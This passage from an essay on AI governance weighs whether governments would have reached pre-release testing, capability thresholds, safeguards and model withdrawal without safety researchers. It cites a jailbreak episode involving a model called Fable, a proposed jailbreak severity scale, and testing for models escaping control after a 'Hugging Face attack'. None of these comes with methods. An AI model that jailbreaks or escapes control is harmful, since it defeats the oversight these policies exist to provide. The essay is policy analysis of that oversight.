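Joshua Achiam, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, has accused the AI safety community of failing to supply standards that governments could use. The Fable episode supports his criticism. Officials had to decide whether a jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, but there was no accepted scale for rating its severity. Anthropic acknowledged this, and only afterwards began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Anthropic also conceded in February that its capability thresholds had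 proved far more ambiguous than it expected, and officials can't enforce a threshold if the company that wrote it can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

Governments did use what researchers gave them. The UK asked companies for thresholds in 2023, and the EU's Code has had detailed requirements since 2025. The Trump administration could have started from either. It had also revoked Biden's reporting rules, so it can't fairly blame researchers for the gap.

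Both points have some merit, because the researchers mostly supplied a procedure and left the companies to set the numbers. This suited a regulator with time to review documents but was little help to an official with a worrying report about a model that millions of people were already using.

### Which components would governments have reached?

Governments would almost certainly have arrived at testing before release on their own. They already require it for drugs and aircraft, and even an administration opposed to AI regulation asked for early access once a model seemed dangerous enough. Without the researchers' work, testing might have come in 2025 or 2026 instead of 2023.

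Governments would probably have tested for some catastrophic harms. The 2026 order covers only cyber capabilities, which the NSA already understood, but governments also employ specialists in biological and nuclear weapons who could have added tests in those fields. They most likely would not have tested for models escaping control until after something like the Hugging Face attack.

Governments would likely also have fixed thresholds in advance, since export officials had done so for decades. Officials would probably have based these thresholds on the amount of computation or on a classified test. They seem less likely to have chosen a public threshold based on a specific dangerous ability, which is the kind that lets outsiders check whether anyone is following the rule.

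Promising safeguards in advance is the part governments were least likely to arrive at soon. Biosafety rules show that they can match precautions to hazards, but those rules came after scientists had handled the organisms for years. In 2026, US officials had a threshold and the power to block a model, but no list of the protections that would make a release acceptable.

Governments, unlike the companies, would readily have arrived at a duty to hold models back. Officials got Fable and Mythos withdrawn in three days. But they used a discretionary power, which lets a government stop any model without requiring it to stop a dangerous one.
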